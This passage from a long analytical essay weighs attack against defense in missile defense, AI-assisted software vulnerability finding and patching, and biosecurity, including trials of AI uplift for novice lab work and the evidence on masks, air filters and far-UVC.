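Deterrence is the most common explanation. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack, even if nothing could stop its missiles. Treaties may also have helped. From 1972 to 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses so that neither side would need to keep adding missiles to overcome them. Some leaders have held back even when they had little to fear from retaliation. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in the Korean War, when the Soviet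 arsenal was still very small.

Luck may have mattered too. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but another officer might have reported an attack.

All four explanations can be partly true, which makes it hard to credit the peace to any one of them. Suppose deterrence and the rest would have given a 95 percent chance of no nuclear attack from 2004 to 2026 without a working defense, and a 97 percent chance with one. Someone who began by thinking the defense was equally likely to work or not should then raise the probability that it works from 50 percent to

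0.97 / (0.97 + 0.95) ≈ 50.5 percent.

The quiet years hardly change the estimate, because people would expect them either way.

### The seven tests

1. Which attack, by whom? Trump's order covered every attacker, which made success almost impossible to define. Guetlein's narrower goal is better, but he would also have to specify how many missiles the defense should stop and with what decoys.

2. By what steps does the defense stop it? Sensors detect the launch and track the objects, the defense picks out the warhead, and an interceptor hits it. The weakest step is picking out the warhead. By 2021, no test of the homeland interceptors had used complex countermeasures.

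3. What does the next attack cost against the next defense? The existing interceptors cost about $70 million each, so four of them cost $280 million, or 14 times the price of a $20 million missile. Guetlein has said he won't put the space interceptors into production unless they are affordable, according to Defense One (2026). Affordability is an easier condition than Nitze's. The United States might be able to afford the planned number and still lose the contest once an enemy built more missiles.

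4. What will the attacker do in reply? Russia has announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a larger ICBM, all designed to counter American defenses. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. Both countries may have other reasons for their programs, but the Soviets warned of such a buildup in 1985.

5. What share of targets will be covered, and when? The first stage is due by the summer of 2028 and the whole system in 2035. Senator Angus King said that covering the whole country seemed to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. The physicists' estimates for space interceptors already leave out Alaska and some northern cities.

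6. What single fault would defeat every layer? The existing defense depends on a few large radars, and one mistake about which object is the warhead could mislead every interceptor. Space interceptors would help here, because they would attack before the missile released its decoys. They would also have weaknesses of their own, since an enemy could shoot them down.

7. What measurable result would show the claim false? The Pentagon could promise that the defense will stop each warhead at least 90 percent of the time and let an independent team choose the decoys and the time of launch. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the defense would need to stop 29 warheads in a row. Even at $600 million a test, twice the top of the current range, that would cost about $17 billion, less than 2 percent of CBO's estimate for the whole system. A defense that stopped each warhead exactly 90 percent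 of the time would still have only a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten.

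## Cybersecurity: does finding flaws make systems safer?

An interceptor can stop at most one missile, so the defender has to buy another for the next one. A software patch works against everyone who tries to exploit the same flaw, and the vendor can copy it to a billion machines for almost nothing. So someone who doubts that missile defense will ever be cheap enough can still be hopeful about computer security.

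Since April 2026, much of that hope has depended on AI. Anthropic announced that month that it didn't plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It did this so they could fix their programs before attackers had a model as good.

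### The fuzzer comparison

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They tested the model for Anthropic, and they base this expectation on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. When testers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that the tools would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzers are now an important defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them on widely used free software.

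This comparison makes sense because a software maker can search a program before releasing it and an attacker usually can't. The new models also find flaws that fuzzers (automated testing tools) miss. According to Anthropic, such tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a popular video program, five million times without catching the problem. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash the machine. That search cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

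But a fuzzer only finds the crash. Someone with rare skills still has to turn it into an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, and the shortage of such people has protected everyone else. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in one part of Firefox. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits and had a working one the next morning. If attackers get the same help, one of the reasons fuzzers turned out well no longer applies.

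Mozilla had already repaired all the flaws in the Firefox test, so those exploits would work only against people who hadn't updated. But in a separate test, the model took full control of ten fully updated programs. The researchers hadn't trained it to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws, so it would be hard to build a model that could repair flaws but not exploit them. The researchers accept that attackers could gain the most at first and that the transition may be "tumultuous" even if companies are careful.

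### Mozilla's argument, step by step

Mozilla makes the more detailed case. Its reasoning about Firefox goes roughly like this:

1. To break in, an attacker needs a flaw that Mozilla hasn't repaired, and usually several, because Firefox runs each website inside a barrier called a sandbox.
2. The number of flaws is large but finite.
3. Until recently, fuzzers missed many of them. Experts could find the rest by reading the code, but there were too few experts to read all of it.
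4. An attacker could therefore spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, while Mozilla had to find them all.
5. AI models can now read code as well as the best experts, so every flaw that a person could find becomes cheap to find.
6. Mozilla repairs the flaws and sends out the update, and attackers run out.

A mechanism-level case should look like this, because people can check each step. In the fifth and boldest step, Mozilla reports that it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find but the model can't, and no flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect future models to discover flaws beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they can reason about.

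Its own results are a reason for some caution. Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and two versions later Mythos Preview led to 271. The better model found about twelve times as many, so it would be risky to assume the next one will find hardly any.

Ecologists have a method that could test this. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks. Two independent searches of a program can give a similar estimate. If one search finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly

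N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first search finds 271 flaws and the second finds 250. If 240 appear in both, the program has about 282 flaws, and the two searches have missed only about one. If only 50 appear in both, the program has about 1,355 flaws, and nearly 900 are undiscovered. These estimates will be too low if both searches miss the same difficult flaws, so the second search should use a different model or human experts.

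New code also adds new flaws. Mozilla concedes that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws could grow as fast as models' ability to find them.

A count of flaws can also overstate the number of ways to break in. One reader of Schneier's April post noticed that the release notes for that version of Firefox credited Claude by name with finding only three flaws, one of them rated "high". Many of the 271 may have been of little use to an attacker.

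Still, Mozilla fixed what the model found, and Firefox normally updates itself. Firefox therefore comes close to meeting Schneier's condition that defenders make the fixes and get them to users quickly. Most programs don't have a full-time security team and automatic updates.

### How many flaws has anyone fixed?

Anthropic also used its models to search free software that volunteers often maintain, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. By November 2, the ledger listed 37,966 findings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 217 of them were marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

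Those figures look terrible, but they leave out a lot. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws within about a month of the launch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November.

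Even for free software, 217 is the lowest available count. Anthropic counts 629 findings for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to its report. And it had told maintainers about only 5,087 findings, so they could hardly have repaired the others. The share of flaws that people have fixed depends heavily on which numbers one uses:

| Repairs | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
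| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 629 with a published fix | 37,966 findings | 1.7% |
| 629 with a published fix | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12% |
| About 96 in Cornelißen's own project | 120 reported to maintainers | 80% |

The third row is the fairest measure of how often free software gets repaired, and its percentage is still far below the roughly 91 percent that defenders needed in the earlier example with 100 flaws. It should rise, because some of those reports were recent. Cornelißen's project is tiny, but it shows that maintainers can fix most of the flaws reported to them when someone checks each finding first and sends proof.

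That checking is slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. This moves the work to maintainers, who may have even less time. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, received 45 reports and assessed 34. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and remained undecided on nine. If each report takes three hours, all 45 would take more than three working weeks.

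Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Glasswing, but only $4 million in donations to groups that support free software. Maintainers can use a model to write repairs as well as to find flaws, but someone they trust still has to read each repair.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,650 in two months. VulnCheck counts this against Anthropic, because the longer a finding is pending, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. This is partly good news for users, who are safer whoever fixes the flaw. But the duplicates also suggest that many of these flaws aren't hard to find, and an attacker could find them next.

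Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic sells the model. Schneier, who had agreed with Mozilla in April, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was refusing to release details. The private repairs may well be the largest part of Glasswing's benefit, but they could be good evidence only if someone independent counted them.

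### Updates also help attackers

An update protects people who install it, but attackers can also use it to learn what was wrong with the old version. Google's security researchers think attackers are using AI to compare the two versions. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that they found the rise in exploitation in 2026 came mainly from fast attacks on known flaws rather than from a large number of new ones. In one case, a security company's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and five more groups followed within the week.

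Suppose half of the remaining machines install an update every h days. The share still exposed after t days is

2^(−t/h)

When h, the time it takes to patch half of the remaining exposed machines, is 14 days, attackers who need four weeks to turn an update into an attack will find 25 percent of machines still exposed. If they need only four days, they will find 82 percent exposed, and defenders would have to cut h to two days to get back to 25 percent. Finding and fixing more flaws doesn't reduce this exposure, and it can increase it by giving attackers more updates to study.

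Many organizations take far longer than two days to install security updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks, and only 40 percent used a second login step besides a password. The paper argues that this neglect may have been fairly rational, because there were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them.

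For example, suppose a break-in takes $10,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 10 percent chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is only $5,000, so a sensible criminal wouldn't try it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same company becomes worth attacking even though its defenses haven't changed. Such companies usually spend more on security after an attack, so they may eventually adapt, as Tabarrok would predict, but only after large losses.

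### Why defenders can't just automate the repairs

In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. If he's right, slow defenders will find it harder to catch up by handing the work to AI.

AI systems do well when they can try something, check the result and try again. This suits attackers, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender often can't tell whether a change has helped, since a quiet week might only mean that nobody attacked. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that people are using. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's view that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

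In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. After a few experiences like that, a company might reasonably decide to test every update for two weeks before installing it, but that is long enough for several groups of attackers to use a flaw the update would have fixed.

Chismon's argument doesn't apply equally to all defenders. Mozilla can test a repair on its own machines before any user gets it. It can also often confirm that a flaw is real, because a tool can check automatically whether a program has misused its memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox flaws of this kind found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Not all of the 34 reports that curl's maintainer received were. AI will probably help software makers defend themselves before it helps a hospital with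 20-year-old equipment, so Mozilla and the NCSC can both be right about the defenders they have in mind.

The difference may also shrink. A company could test changes on a copy of its network and let AI make only the ones that are easy to reverse. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses. The NCSC is building an AI defense for government networks and other critical systems, but he warns organizations not to wait for it.

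### Which numbers would show that defense is winning?

In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued updates at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is some evidence against the worst fears, though good defense isn't the only possible explanation. If criminals already knew of more flaws than they had time to exploit, finding more wouldn't help them much. For the same reason, removing flaws might not reduce attacks until criminals start to run short of them.

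The warnings have also grown stronger since then. In November, Google said in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks. The post also promoted Google's own defenses. By December, the NCSC had told all organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI had changed the risks they face.

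The share of published flaws that attackers use is weak evidence of safety, though optimists often cite it. It has fallen to 1.4 percent from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023, The Next Web reported, using VulnCheck's figures. But in half a year, the number of flaws that attackers used rose 10 percent. The share fell by about a quarter (1.10/1.45 ≈ 0.76) because the number of published flaws rose 45 percent. Researchers could lower it further by publishing thousands of harmless flaws.

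VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the usual rate. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the alarm about Mythos was overblown. The low number could equally be a sign of success, because flaws fixed before attackers notice them should seldom lead to attacks.

The number of flaws that attackers use is closer to what people care about. The Google figures mentioned earlier show the monthly rate rising by about two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's increase at almost 100 percent, while VulnCheck's is 10 percent. The size of the increase depends a lot on the list and the period, but none of these sources found a fall.

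In May, Google reported that criminals with a record of large campaigns had an exploit, built with AI's help, for a flaw that ordinary scanning tools miss. Google found out before they could use it widely and worked with the software's maker, and The Next Web reported that this prevented the planned attack. The case can support either side. It shows that criminals can use AI to help build exploits and that defenders can sometimes act first, but one case can't show how often this happens.

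Counts of flaws, patches and reports measure activity. Even counts of attacks don't show whether defense is outpacing offense, because they also depend on how much attackers spend.

The price of an exploit would be a better measure. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. One broker, Crowdfense, offered up to $3 million for a way into a phone in 2019, and $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone in 2024. That suggests phones had become harder to break into, although richer buyers could also have pushed up the price, and Crowdfense may not have bought any exploits at the prices it advertised. If Mozilla is right, the price of a Firefox exploit should rise until hardly anyone can supply one. The price should fall if AI lowers the cost of making exploits faster than Mozilla eliminates the remaining flaws.

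A government could pay skilled testers to try to break into 100 ordinary organizations each year, with the same budget each time and the best tools that criminals could get. If the testers got into 60 one year and 40 the next, defense would very probably have gained on attackers of that kind. A fall from 60 to 55 could easily be due to chance.

### Removing whole kinds of flaw

A reader of Schneier's post asked whether Mozilla was learning how to prevent flaws like the ones it had fixed. Otherwise, the reader wrote, it would be "patching something similar again next month". The alternative to repeated patching is to write software in ways that rule out whole kinds of mistakes.

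Many serious flaws let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Older programming languages such as C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid this, while memory-safe languages such as Rust block most of these mistakes. Google now writes much of its new Android code in memory-safe languages. Memory flaws made up 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. In 2025, Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these flaws per line as its older C and C++ code.

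These are some of the best field results in computer security, and Google got them without rewriting most of the old code. They also help address the biggest weakness in Mozilla's argument, which is that programmers keep adding flaws. If a flaw is never introduced, nobody has to report it, fix it or install an update before attackers can exploit it.

But Mozilla can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and it notes that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw, though very common ones. The exploit that Google reported in May relied on a mistake in a program's logic, which a memory-safe language would not have prevented. Memory-safe programs can also contain memory flaws, because code that controls hardware sometimes has to bypass the protection. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' data apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

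Formal proof goes further than testing. Programmers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that it does so, with a computer checking each step. In a study published in 2011, researchers used a fuzzer to test compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. They found more than 325 bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tested had some. In CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, they found a few bugs in the unproved parts but none in the proved part after about six years of computing time.

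Formally verified software has also withstood human attackers. In 2015, the US defense research agency DARPA tested an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core. DARPA gave a team of hackers six weeks and inside access to part of the helicopter's computer system, but they couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

The main limit has been labor. Proving seL4 correct took roughly 20 person-years, though it has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and a modern browser has tens of millions. AI could greatly reduce the labor needed for both proofs and rewriting. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that some well-equipped companies may be able to prove all their software correct, but doubts that this will help the many companies that still run old programs.

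A proof also covers only what people thought to specify. In 2018, researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak data from one program to another, a flaw that proofs about software alone hadn't ruled out.

### The seven tests

1. Which attack, by whom? Mozilla's case covers an attacker who needs an unrepaired flaw in an up-to-date browser. It doesn't cover someone with a stolen password. In the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies got into real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

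2. By what steps does the defense stop it? Someone finds the flaw, confirms it, repairs it and releases an update, and users install it. Firefox does well on all of these. For free software that volunteers maintain, the weakest steps are confirming and repairing. For companies with old systems, it is installing.

3. What does the next attack cost against the next defense? If the OpenBSD search produced about 40 findings, each cost either side roughly $500. Suppose a repair takes another $5,000 of an engineer's time. The defender then pays 11 times as much as the attacker for each flaw, but one repair can protect every user. That is a bargain for a browser and a poor deal for a company whose program nobody else uses. For sabotage, finding flaws may be a small part of the attacker's bill. A model that reads code couldn't have replaced the spies that Stuxnet's makers needed.

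4. What will the attacker do in reply? Attackers already seem to be studying updates and striking before people install them. As browsers get harder to break into, more attackers will probably steal passwords or look for organizations that update late.

5. What share of targets will be covered, and when? Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them by November, and about a third of British businesses promised to install updates within two weeks. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to start publishing serious flaws after 30 days, according to EconoTimes. The usual wait is 90 days, Anthropic explained in May. The change will press maintainers to hurry, and it will help attackers whenever they don't.

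6. What single fault would defeat every layer? If most defenders search with the same model, they will all miss the same flaws, and an attacker with a different model could find them. A flaw in one popular piece of free software can also expose thousands of products that include it.

7. What measurable result would show the claim false? Mozilla could predict that in 2028 no skilled team with $100,000 and the best models on sale will be able to build a working exploit for the current version of Firefox within a month, and offer a large prize to any team that does. For the wider claim, the yearly break-in tests would be enough. If testers with the same budget got into as many ordinary organizations in 2029 as in 2027, defense wouldn't have outpaced offense for most of the people who need it.

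## Biosecurity: can a defense work against a pathogen nobody has seen?

A company that installs a software update late can often restore its files from a backup, but a person may die before a vaccine arrives. A contagious pathogen also keeps spreading without further work by the attacker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has some hope that defenders can keep up in computer security. He is much less hopeful about biology, and many specialists agree.

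### Why biology seems to favor attackers

Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in The Course Correct, that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology." Germs spread by themselves, while defenders have to detect them and then quickly vaccinate or treat huge numbers of people. Amodei thinks new technology might change this, but until it does, he would rely mainly on stopping people from making biological weapons.

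He worries that AI could let people without years of training cause a plague. The people who can do so today usually have good careers and a lot to lose, and very few want to kill millions of strangers. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the necessary laboratory skills. If one in a million of them would commit mass murder whatever the punishment, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30.

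Esvelt doesn't think a catastrophe is inevitable or even especially likely. He expects vaccines to come too late against some germs, but he thinks protective equipment and germ-killing light could make a country nearly immune to them. This hopeful claim is about particular defenses, so people can test it.

### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

People who doubt the danger point out that laboratory work is hard to learn from a text. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with a trained virologist, failed to kill anyone with germs and turned to nerve gas. Few other groups have tried. Amodei takes their rarity seriously, since the work takes months, the germ might infect the attacker, and it can't be aimed at particular people. But he considers this weak protection, because motives can change and one attacker may be enough.

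Researchers can test how much skill matters by giving beginners harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

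This doesn't show that AI was useless, because the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of finishing by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on most tasks, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that people learn this work by watching it done.

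A later analysis suggests that bad advice caused much of the trouble. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported what they and a colleague found in the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. They worked with the research organization RAND and with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that Esvelt co-founded. In one task, the original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having picked the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent, although nobody knows how many of the others would have failed at it even with a workable plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

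AI has helped much more with planning than with hands-on work. In a study described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also found that beginners with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, so hands-on work may be getting easier for them too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos that had too few participants to settle the question.

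In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. That seems right, because the best evidence for the barrier comes from AI models now more than a year old. But skill is only one obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

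### A new vaccine for each germ

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received it on March 16. On December 2, Britain authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the genome came out. No one had ever developed a vaccine for a new disease so quickly. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use. But about 3 million people had died by the end of 2020, and a year later fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

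In 2021, the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that doubles every five days would double 20 times in that period if nothing slowed it. One case would become 2²⁰, or about a million. In practice, an outbreak may already have 1,000 cases when the 100 days begin:

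| Time to double | Doublings in 100 days | Cases after 100 days, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | About 1 billion |
| 10 days | 10 | About 1 million |
| 20 days | 5 | 32,000 |

Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay home, so the first row overstates the danger. But the Omicron variant of Covid came close to matching it. Esvelt notes that Omicron had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it. People might have taken more care if Omicron had been deadlier.

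Drugs face a similar delay, with some exceptions. In June 2020, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. It worked by calming the patient's immune response, so nobody had to design it for the virus. Doctors can't count on finding such a drug for the next disease.

The bottom row of the table shows how vaccines could still succeed. If other measures slow the doubling time to 20 days, a vaccine that takes 100 days arrives when there are 32,000 cases.

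### Finding an outbreak sooner

Officials who notice an outbreak at half as many cases gain one doubling time. If cases double every five days, noticing it at 1,000 cases instead of a million gives them about 50 more days.

Most sewage monitoring looks for known germs. Esvelt wants laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in their samples and look for anything growing exponentially, which could reveal a germ nobody has seen. This would matter most for a disease whose symptoms appear late. HIV, for example, spread for decades before doctors noticed AIDS in 1981.

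Early warning saves lives only if people act on it. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid on January 30, 2020, but many governments waited until March to impose strict measures. If infections double every five days, they grow more than 300-fold during a six-week delay. Esvelt suggests a phone system that would tell people when someone a few social connections away tests positive, so they could take precautions before the disease reached them.

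### When halving transmission twice is enough

Masks, cleaner air and germ-killing light don't depend on knowing which airborne germ is spreading, so people can install or stockpile them in advance. They also don't have to be perfect. If each case infects three other people, and two independent measures each halve transmission, each case infects

3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

other people, and the outbreak shrinks. This works only if the measures cover nearly everyone. If both measures cover the same half of contacts, the other half still spread the disease at the full rate, and each case infects

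3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 1.9

other people. The difference becomes enormous after ten rounds of infection:

| Protection | People each case infects | New cases in round ten, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| Both measures, all contacts | 0.75 | 56 |
| Each measure covers half of contacts, chosen independently | 1.7 | 187,000 |
| Both measures cover the same half | 1.9 | 537,000 |
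| Perfect protection for half of contacts | 1.5 | 58,000 |

Even perfect protection will not stop the outbreak if it covers only half of contacts. Two measures that each halve transmission need to cover about 89 percent of contacts to stop it. These figures ignore immunity.

The measures must also be independent. An air filter and an ultraviolet lamp might each remove nearly all the virus that lingers in a room, but neither does much about a cough at close range. If half of infections happen at close range, the two devices together reduce a reproduction number of 3 only to about 1.5.

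### What the devices do outside the laboratory

In laboratory tests, an N95 mask must catch at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to filter. Field results are much weaker. In a trial in Bangladesh during the Covid pandemic, researchers promoted masks in half of 600 villages, which raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. Most people in those villages still weren't wearing masks properly, so the trial measured the effect of a partly successful campaign. Masks could do more if everyone wore them.

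Esvelt would first equip essential workers, whom he puts at about 10 percent of Americans, or 34 million people. Reusable masks at $40 each would cost about $1.4 billion, roughly a thousandth of CBO's estimate for Golden Dome. He would prefer a comfortable powered respirator that blows filtered air to the wearer, but no one had developed a cheap enough version when he wrote. He also warned that even the best-prepared countries didn't have enough protective equipment for most key workers.

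**Air filters.** HEPA filters catch at least 99.97 percent of fine particles in standard tests, and a portable purifier costs a few hundred dollars. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that British researchers gave purifiers to 48 nursing homes, compared them with 47 others, and found no evidence that residents had fewer winter respiratory infections. According to its headline, purifiers work only if people use them properly. Improper use may well explain the result, but it is also likely during a pandemic. Airliners avoid this problem because their ventilation is built in, though few buildings change their air as often. Esvelt notes that airliners do so more than 20 times an hour, and that passengers were considerably safer from Covid there than in other indoor spaces.

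Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps have killed germs in hospitals for decades, but their light can harm skin and eyes, so it must not reach anyone in the room. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports an Australian trial that put such lamps in the common areas of homes for older people. The trial recorded 596 infections and found no significant difference within each study period, but a model of the whole trial showed 12.2 percent fewer infections with the lamps. This evidence is encouraging but weak because the two analyses gave different results.

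If a 12 percent reduction applied directly to transmission, it would lower a reproduction number of 3 only to about 2.6, and it would take nine such measures to get below 1. But the lamps may have worked better than that in the rooms that had them. If 30 percent of infections happened in common areas and the lamps prevented 40 percent of those, total infections would fall by the same 12 percent.

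Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has such a short wavelength that it hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so the lamps can be used while people are in the room. In a 2022 study, researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-UVC lamps cut the number in the air by about 98 percent.

Nobody has yet shown that far-UVC light prevents disease on a large scale. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents, but only two of the homes had the lamps, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. An outbreak that missed one of those two homes by chance could make the lamps look very effective. One of the paper's listed affiliations is with UV Medico, a company that makes such lamps. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly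 (PRiVII)* describes a better test, in which some parts of each home get far-UVC lamps and others get otherwise identical lamps that give only visible light.

Cost has been another obstacle. Esvelt estimated that far-UVC cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters in 2022. American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square meters of floor space, so lighting them all would have cost at least $900 billion a year. Common infections cost the United States about $300 billion a year. If the lamps prevented 30 percent of that loss, they would pay for themselves at about $1,000 a year per 100 square meters. Some lamps now sell for a few hundred dollars, but very few buildings have them.

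Researchers can test these defenses against real airborne viruses without waiting for an attack, because colds and flu return every winter. That makes the defenses much easier to test under real conditions than missile interceptors.

### How people eradicated smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is one of the clearest examples of a successful defense. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later.

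The vaccinators didn't have to reach everyone, because they could vaccinate the people around each case they found, a method called ring vaccination. It worked because smallpox spread fairly slowly, mostly after patients had an obvious rash, and because the vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure. One dose gave years of protection, and the freeze-dried vaccine stayed effective in hot weather. The virus had no animal hosts and changed too little to make the vaccine ineffective. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite the Cold War.

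Even with these advantages, the last natural case of smallpox came 181 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796. Polio has had a vaccine since 1955 and still isn't gone, partly because most infected people have no symptoms, which makes them hard to find. Covid is even harder to eradicate because it spreads before symptoms appear, infects animals and keeps changing. Smallpox shows that people can eradicate a disease, but most of what made that possible was particular to smallpox. Also, nobody was trying to make the virus harder to stop.

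### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made them, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned against doing so.

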